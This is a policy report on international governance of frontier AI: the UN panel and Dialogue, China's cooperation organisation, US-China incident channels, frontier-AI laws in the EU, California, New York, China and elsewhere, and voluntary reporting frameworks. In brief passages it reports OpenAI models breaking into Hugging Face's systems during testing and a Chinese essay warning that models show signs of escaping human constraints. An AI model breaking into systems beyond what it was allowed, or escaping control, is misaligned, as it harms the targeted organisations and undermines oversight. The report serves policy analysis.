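The UN has started with evidence and discussion. Its scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Their decision may make the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves those governments to decide how much evidence is enough to act on.

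The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July, also in Geneva, with companies, scientists and campaigners alongside the member states. Its powers are deliberately modest. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the Dialogue does not negotiate treaties and that the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

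The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, by which they meant help with skills, computing power and the ability to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable because, according to figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite, more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub, and American and Chinese companies run over 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

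This is awkward for Ryan's proposal. He wants the most exposed states at the centre of standard-setting, but their governments might prefer to spend the time on access to AI. A possible bargain could follow the nuclear treaty, which offered peaceful technology to states that gave up weapons. Poorer countries could get computing power and training in return for reporting incidents and refusing to host developers who are avoiding tests. Camelli and de Mooij want a roadmap with one annex on evaluating frontier models and another on access to computing, data and skills. Such a bargain would do less to restrain the United States and China, which already have the technology.

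Some participants in a later Brookings discussion thought the Geneva meeting had given governments in the global South their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found the discussions there abstract. Participants also noted that the panel has a three-year term but the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

The UN Security Council took up AI on 23 September 2026. Unlike the dialogue, the Council can impose legal duties on every member state. In 2004, it required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in theory require them to secure the weights of dangerous AI models in the same way. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could only extend to other countries rules that both already accepted. In July, participants in the Brookings discussion similarly doubted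 that the General Assembly would achieve much without US-China cooperation on specific problems.

### China's organisation and its warnings

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. They say China wants to help other countries build their own AI capabilities and narrow an "intelligence gap", and they contrast this approach with an exclusive club.

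That offer is close to what governments ranked first in Geneva, but the organisation is far from universal and only slightly larger than the American-led Pax Silica. Participants in the Brookings discussion observed that China's organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and called it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' capabilities by releasing models that anyone can download. Several feared that the two organisations together would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two blocs.

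Supporters of universal rules gained better evidence of Chinese interest in safety in November 2026. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The same month, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

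Party officials read Qiushi, so the essay is harder to dismiss than a speech to foreigners. But the warning commits China to nothing, and it suits a government that wants a larger part in writing global rules. Participants in the Brookings discussion disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. Some thought the policymakers would wait for evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change their minds.

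### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have made some progress through direct talks. According to GCSP, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. He met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. That discussion did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

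Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. At its end, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts it cites thought such working groups could stop problems from escalating.

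The announcement left out most of what an alert system needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Commentators in China saw the same gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November round to settle what counts as a serious risk, and for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what follows if it doesn't.

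A recent case shows why those definitions matter. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. If the channel had existed, Washington could have called this a domestic matter between two companies, and Beijing could have replied that models able to break into Hugging Face could also break into Chinese systems. Each government will be tempted to define an incident so that it hears about the other's failures without disclosing its own.

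On 10 November Bessent said he expected that in the next stage the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so the United States could share testing methods without requiring anyone to use them.

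Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a general remark by Xi about human control but no military pledge, so the evidence for the pledge is mainly Bessent's word. The pledge would also be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just pressed a button.

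The two governments had planned a round of their AI dialogue for November, but neither account describes one. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the countries had agreed to talk about risks and should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

The commitments so far are narrow. They set no limit on what either country may train, require no tests, provide for no inspections and involve no other state. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American accusations of AI theft have added to mistrust between the two countries. But the talks have survived quite serious disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including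 chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Export controls could be a bigger obstacle if the talks ever turned to verification. The easiest thing to check would be how many chips each country has and where it keeps them. China would then have to give American officials a list they could use to trace smuggled chips and close gaps in the controls. It would have good reason to refuse unless the United States promised not to use the list that way, a promise Washington would find hard to make. The chip restrictions at the centre of Amodei's coalition therefore make a later agreement with China more difficult, although they might also give the United States something to trade for it.

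### Whether it will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can overcome these conflicts. They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology, and regulators have far less money than the companies they oversee. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, which they say is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. They conclude that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis, such as a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets or a visible loss of control over an AI system.

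They base this on what happened in other fields. Five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires them to warn other countries of accidents whose radiation could cross a border. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies.

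Crises also produce bad responses. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed reaction to COVID-19 as a warning. They think the outcome depends on whether people see the event as a shared problem, whether someone has the authority to act and others accept it, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether the main players' interests align. The Chernobyl convention fits this account, since the International Atomic Energy Agency was already almost thirty years old and could host the negotiations.

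They therefore want governments and companies to prepare in advance:

- Diplomats should draft treaty texts that states can adopt quickly, including agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks.
- AI safety and security institutes should have a formal role in emergencies and the money to perform it. Governments should decide beforehand what would trigger emergency powers, and keep those powers under democratic control.
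- Engineers should develop ways to shut models down, contain failures and distribute repairs.
- Officials and experts should plan how to explain a crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.
- Governments and experts should set up private lines of communication, like those of the Cold War.
- Companies should have trusted ways to share information with governments, because they hold most of the data about what their models can do and how they fail.

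The September agreement between the United States and China is a partial counterexample, since it came without a catastrophe. But Wilkinson and colleagues allow for limited cooperation in narrow areas, and the agreement followed a year of smaller shocks. They also wanted governments to prepare a line of communication, among other things.

Their theory is less convincing for a crisis that divides the two powers. If a Chinese model shut down an American power grid, Washington might retaliate before finding out whether anyone intended the attack. During the pandemic, the United States and China accused each other over the origin of the virus, and Beijing limited what outside investigators could see. The scale of the crisis also matters. Chernobyl was bad enough to frighten governments but small enough for them to recover, and the first AI disaster may not be.

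Even people who reject the prediction have reason to prepare, because draft treaties, emergency channels and ways to shut down models would also help governments that reached an agreement in calmer times.

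## Whether different regulatory traditions rule out common standards

Any treaty or shared test for frontier AI would have to fit laws that governments have already written, and those laws follow different regulatory traditions. The EU tends to set out detailed duties in advance. The United States relies more on disclosure and on lawsuits after harm, while Britain leaves most matters to the regulator of each sector. Japanese ministries steer companies through guidance, and in China the Communist Party and the state direct them. If these traditions are entrenched enough, governments could agree that frontier AI is dangerous and still be unable to adopt a common standard.

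### The law in seven places

| Place | What triggers the rules | Main duties | Who oversees them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, for the stricter tier | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
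| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with faster incident reports and disclosure of ownership | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| China | Offering generative AI to the public in China | Security assessment and filing; controls on content and training data; labelling | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
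| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, plus two further tests | Assess and manage risks | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | None for frontier models | None that bind developers | Ministries, through guidance | None |
| United Kingdom | None for frontier models | None that bind developers | AI Security Institute, without legal powers | None |

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Every such developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, so its developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The developer can contest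 the presumption but must supply the evidence.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require changes, or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine developers, up to a maximum given in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission says it would rather begin with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

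The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or works inside a medical device. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the dates for the act's duties on general-purpose models did not change. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

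The same law gave the AI Office the power to supervise most products that developers build on their own general-purpose models, such as chatbots. The office can also inspect a developer's premises in the EU and impose penalties for each day that the developer ignores an order. The EU has therefore relaxed its timetable for ordinary AI products but tightened central control over the companies that matter most for frontier AI.

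California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must write and publish their own safety frameworks. The state doesn't tell them which tests to run, but they break the law if they ignore their own frameworks or make false statements about the risks. The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger.

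New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators promised to amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendments replaced the cost test with California's revenue test of $500 million, a change that National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) had described in advance.

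Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the New York and California laws now match closely but not completely. New York also requires developers to disclose who owns them, and its new office can write further rules. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Penalties under the December terms could reach $3 million for repeat violations, but the same firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* (2026) puts the cap in the amended law at $1 million per violation.

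Both state laws face a challenge from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over "onerous" AI laws. The task force can argue that a state law burdens trade between states, conflicts with federal law or violates free speech. The order also makes some federal money, including broadband grants, conditional on states not enforcing such laws, according to the Takshashila Institution. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it. An attempt in Congress to ban new state AI rules for ten years failed in 2025, and by March 2026 the White House was urging legislators to try again to override state laws, Cooley reported.

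This dispute matters to other governments because the state laws are the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers. The review that Trump created with Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the EU would have no American law to align with.

China regulates AI services and pays little attention to model size. Its main rules, the Generative AI Measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. The Takshashila Institution notes that they leave out research, companies' internal use and services sold only abroad. A developer could therefore train an extremely capable model, use it internally and export it without being covered by them. Providers that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. Their models may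 not produce content that undermines the state and should reflect "core socialist values". Unusually, Chinese officials have set pass marks for these assessments. Under a technical document issued in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones.

Of the other countries, only South Korea has a binding law that uses a compute threshold. Its AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026, and an accompanying decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Schwab and colleagues explain that, to be covered, a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. Developers of such models must assess and manage risks, but neither the act nor the decree created a channel for reporting serious incidents. When Schwab and colleagues finished their research, the government was consulting on a notice that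 might partly fill this gap. The fine for defying a corrective order is tiny for a frontier developer, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

Japan passed an AI promotion law in 2025 that asks companies to cooperate with government policy and contains no penalties. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute relies on companies to submit their models and cannot order them to change anything. The Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act cover some uses of AI, but neither puts a duty on developers simply for making a general-purpose model.

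### One model under seven sets of rules

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $20 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It is one of the best models in the world at finding flaws in software. The company releases it in all seven places in February 2027, when New York's law will be in force.

The model is at thirty times the EU threshold, so the company should have notified the Commission well before release, and it must have test results and a plan for reducing the risks. The maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million. The model is at three times the threshold in California and New York, and the company's revenue is well above the minimum there, so it must publish its framework and a report on the new model. Breaking one of these rules could cost it $1 million, or 0.005 percent of its revenue.

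South Korea's rules probably apply too, since the model is both large and state of the art, though the company could dispute how severe its risks are. China's rules would apply because the company is offering the model to the public, and they would also apply to a model a thousandth of the size. The leading American developers, however, do not offer their models in China. In Japan and the United Kingdom, the release itself triggers no duty. The British institute might ask to test the model, and a Japanese ministry that wanted to buy it would ask the company to complete a checklist.

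Much of the paperwork overlaps.

| Document | Where the company could use it | What it would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, New York, the EU; as background in South Korea | Add the wider European list of risks; keep sensitive details out of the published version |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | The EU, South Korea, both US states in summary; the UK and Japan by agreement | Translate, and explain the results in each law's terms |
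| Incident report | New York, California, the EU | Check each law's definition; send it within New York's 72 hours |
| Content-safety assessment | China | Start again, because the questions are mostly about political and social content |

The deadlines for incident reports differ, but a company that meets the shortest one will usually meet the others. The differing definitions of a reportable incident cause more trouble. If a company's model rejected thousands of disabled job applicants in breach of European law, the company might have to report a serious incident in the EU. It would have nothing to report in California, where the law covers mass casualties, enormous damage and dangerous loss of control. These differences add work, but no law forbids the company to do what another requires.

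Conflicts in which obeying one government means disobeying another are rarer. One concerns political content. Another Trump order described by the Takshashila Institution requires the AI that US federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A model that met China's rules on political speech would be unlikely to qualify. A company could meet both sets of rules by putting different filters on the same model, at some cost.

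Secrecy law could create another conflict, which would be harder to resolve. Suppose the company learns from the classified hacking test under Executive Order 14409 that its model can break into a common type of industrial controller. The EU expects the company to assess this kind of risk, but American secrecy law might prevent it from telling the AI Office the result. The company could repeat the test with its own unclassified methods, if it had them. For the most dangerous capabilities, the obstacle to common standards would be governments' unwillingness to share secrets, whatever their regulatory traditions.

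### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

The best evidence on a wider group of countries is the mapping by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty middle-power jurisdictions. They split each text into individual provisions and sorted them into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. They used a language model to help find and classify provisions, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each country.

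The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 relevant provisions. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, even if it covers only a particular sector, so agreement on what to govern is fairly broad. There is much less agreement on whether the provisions should be legally binding. Only 85 of them (22 percent) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. About half the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

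The gap is clearest in evaluation. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on it, but only six of those provisions are binding. Schwab and colleagues conclude that only the EU legally requires evaluation, although they also count Article 30 of the South Korean act as binding. Their conclusion is fair in substance, because Article 30 mainly expects companies to try to get certified, which is much weaker than the European duty to test.

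The other governments get models tested without such a duty. Britain, Japan and Canada test models themselves, with the developer's consent. Singapore and India publish methods that others may use. Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on bodies that already had authority for another reason, such as a central bank that supervises lenders or a state government that buys software.

Much of this variety comes from existing institutions. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, nearly four in five existed before they took on AI. Governments tend to assign AI to regulators they already have, which apply rules to the companies they already supervise. South Korea's only provision on reporting serious AI incidents, for example, is in guidance for financial companies, so it would not apply to a model that failed in a hospital.

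The numbers understate how much pressure some governments can exert without a statute. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignored it could lose its licence. Neither example shows that guidance would work on a foreign AI developer, which may have no licence to lose and little business with the ministry.

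There is also less agreement on testing than the number of provisions implies. Most documents name a kind of test without stating what result would count as a failure. "Human uplift" testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, so it is the obvious way to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Only two of the documents include it, the EU's code of practice for developers and the British institute's account of its methods. Even so, the same test appears in two different regulatory traditions, since the EU code is tied to the most detailed AI law in the world and the British institute has no legal powers.

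Schwab and colleagues took the categories for their mapping partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. They also excluded the United States and China, so the mapping provides little evidence about whether the two countries with the leading developers could accept the same standard.

### A treaty across traditions

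Governments have tried to write a binding AI treaty that would suit several legal systems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel were among the non-members that helped negotiate it. Parties agree to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the design of an AI system to its retirement.

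The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States and some others wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and to cover companies only where a government chose to include them. The European Commission, which was finishing the AI Act at the time, wanted companies covered from the start. Under the compromise, every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to those companies directly or take "other appropriate measures".

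Governments have begun to use both options. According to the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway will apply the principles directly to private companies. The EU will do the same by enforcing the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

The other main dispute was over national security. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also exempts most research and development, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

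These compromises kept the Americans and the British in, and both signed on the first day. But the compromises also removed most of what would matter for frontier AI. A government could join, leave its developers under voluntary pledges and describe the pledges as appropriate measures. The research exemption may cover the period when a company trains a model and uses it internally. The security and defence exemptions cover governments' own work on cyberweapons. The treaty has no compute threshold and requires no particular test. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their mapping because it has no provisions specifically for general-purpose models.

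Its progress since then has been slow. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. The Council of Europe says that the signatories include all the G7 members, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. China and South Korea have not signed. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and as of late October nobody else had.

The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. Unless one of them does, those three ratifications will have to come from the fifteen other members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty takes effect about three months after these conditions are met. Even if four more governments ratified before the end of December 2026, it would not come into force until April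 2027.

Slow ratification is weak evidence of a clash of traditions, because treaties usually take time. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, opened in November 2001 and came into force in July 2004. The AI convention can roughly match that only if the four ratifications it still needs arrive almost at once. The AI convention's terms are better evidence. Negotiators from different traditions agreed on a text by letting each government keep its existing law. The EU, for example, cited its own AI Act in the declaration it made when ratifying.

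### Which differences block agreement

Differences in wording are the easiest to overcome. Schwab and colleagues found four descriptions of the danger that people might lose control of AI. The United Arab Emirates' ethical principles rule out systems that could autonomously hurt or deceive people. Officials in New South Wales ask whether a system has a working kill switch and limits on copying itself. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer should not proceed while the risk is unacceptable. These rules differ, but one set of tests could inform all four.

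New York and California show that governments can also harmonise legal definitions quickly when they want to. They had advantages that countries lack, including a shared constitution, the same companies and a governor determined to change her state's bill. Even so, governments beyond these two states have used the figure of 10²⁶ operations. It appears in President Joe Biden's now-revoked 2023 order on AI and South Korea's decree, as well as in both state laws. Negotiators can align numbers like this more easily than written descriptions of the technology or its output. Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions in the mapping that define general-purpose AI rely on such descriptions instead.

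Differences in legal force are a bigger obstacle. Two governments can use the same test even if one fines companies for skipping it and the other only asks them to take it, but they cannot honestly promise each other equal enforcement. A developer that faces a $600 million fine in one market and a $1 million fine in another will give more attention to the first. If it faces no penalty at home, it can also stop cooperating as soon as the tests become inconvenient.

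Regulatory tradition is a poor explanation for this gap, because American law already requires the government to approve new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors before anyone may use them, and Britain does much the same. Both countries have so far chosen light rules for AI, but a future Congress or Parliament could choose differently without breaking with the country's legal traditions.

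Medicines also show that governments can share standards while making separate decisions. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. They worked out a common format for the file a company submits when it applies to sell a new drug. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve the drug. South Korea's regulator joined the council in 2016 and China's in 2017. A frontier AI developer could similarly prepare one safety file for Brussels, Sacramento, Seoul and London.

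That comparison has two weaknesses. Every drug regulator in the group could already block a company's product from sale, so companies had a strong reason to help simplify the paperwork. Most governments have no such power over AI models. Drug regulators also broadly agreed on how to run a clinical trial, whereas most provisions in the mapping do not define what it means for a model to pass.

Differences of purpose are the hardest to reconcile. The EU wants to protect fundamental rights as well as public safety, while California's law is aimed at preventing catastrophes. The Trump administration's priority is to keep America's lead in AI. China's leaders want AI to grow without weakening the party's control over information. No common rule on political content could satisfy both China and the EU, and a standard covering every harm on the EU's list would probably lose Washington's support.

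The purposes overlap most on biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, where every government has something to lose. There is little national law on these dangers. Among the 127 prohibitions in the mapping, Schwab and colleagues found one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Negotiators would therefore have few existing rules to build on or dismantle. Secrecy would be a larger problem, because governments treat these dangers as matters of national security, which they excluded from the Council of Europe's treaty.

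Different regulatory traditions therefore do little to prevent countries from adopting common tests and definitions or a common safety file. They make equal enforcement harder, mainly because governments assign AI to regulators with very different powers. Whether a wider agreement is possible probably depends more on disagreements that tradition does not explain, about what AI rules are for and which secrets to share.

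### What would settle the question

From January 2027, the EU, California and New York will all have rules in force for the same few developers. The first serious incident that falls under all three will show whether a company can send essentially the same report to each authority. A more revealing sign will be whether the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, accepts results from the British institute's voluntary tests or makes the developer repeat the testing. If it accepts them, differences in legal force matter less than they appear to. A court ruling or an act of Congress against the state laws would suggest that they do matter, at least for the United States.

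If Japan, Canada or Britain ratifies the Council of Europe's treaty, that country's government will have to declare how it intends to deal with private companies. It would be moving towards the European approach if it pointed to binding duties, but listing its existing voluntary schemes would confirm that the treaty changes very little.

Governments could also run a fairly cheap experiment in which the testing bodies of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea each examine the same model with their own methods, without seeing the others' results, and then compare their judgements. If they disagreed about whether the model was dangerous, they would need to work on the science and the definitions before attempting a treaty. If they agreed on that and differed only over what the developer had to do next, they could adopt a common test immediately and argue about enforcement separately.

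## Whether voluntary norms and one region's laws change what developers do elsewhere

A common test or safety file helps only if developers behave differently because of it. Democracies have mostly tried to influence developers without a treaty, by agreeing on principles, collecting pledges from companies and testing models with the companies' consent. The EU also has a binding law, which might change how companies behave in other countries. These effects are hard to measure because several leading developers wrote safety policies before any government asked for them, so they would probably have done some of what they do now anyway.

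### Principles and summit declarations

The OECD's 2019 AI principles call for AI that is safe, transparent and respectful of human rights, with someone accountable for how it works. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the OECD's secretary-general said in February 2026 that fifty countries adhere to them. The principles' clearest effect has been on how laws define AI. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. This shared definition makes laws easier to compare, but it doesn't establish when a model is too dangerous for a developer to release.

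The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The United States and China have signed some of the summit declarations and refused others.

| Summit | United States | China | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity |
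| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Delhi Declaration |

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, treats companies' voluntary commitments as the most significant result of the Seoul summit. They are also the easiest part of the summit process to test, because the companies promised to publish something, while the governments' declarations contain little that anyone could check.

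### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

In October 2023 the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the code lists eleven voluntary actions, including finding and reducing risks, securing models, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework of 39 questions about how an organisation manages AI risks, with answers that anyone can read.

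*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, and draws on a survey of 110 people in the field and interviews with some of those involved. Nine of the organisations were Japanese and seven American, and the other eight came from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were in the first group to report, but Meta and xAI were not. Three reports came from organisations with fewer than ten employees, and one of the earliest came from a preparatory school. Chinese developers could not take part, because the framework is open only to organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that adhere to its principles.

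The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details about particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Organisations could answer many questions by saying whether they did something, without explaining how. Few reports gave figures such as error rates, and most did not separate what an organisation already did from what it planned. Some of the largest developers had the most to disclose but mainly linked to policies already on their websites.

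The OECD's own analysis (2025) was more positive, finding that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The two readings are compatible, since the OECD summarised what organisations said about themselves, while Bogen and colleagues asked whether an outsider could verify it. Bogen and colleagues did find one benefit inside companies, which was that writing a report could help an organisation find gaps in its policies and settle who was responsible for what. This is a change in conduct, although the evidence for it comes from the people who took part.

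On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with separate questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications and companies that use them. The OECD (2026) says more than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Only 25 had reported under the first version by early that month. The new version is easier to fill in, and companies' answers are easier to compare. But *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of how large companies respond to AI risks, points out that a company could describe its risk management at length without naming a single risk it faces or anything it does about that risk. It recommends that companies report against a fixed list of controls and link each control to a risk.

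Political support for the process is uneven. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers commended the revised framework as a key platform for aligning companies' risk reporting. Tanner and colleagues noted that the texts G7 leaders published at Évian three weeks later did not mention it.

### How well companies kept the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the companies were to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this.

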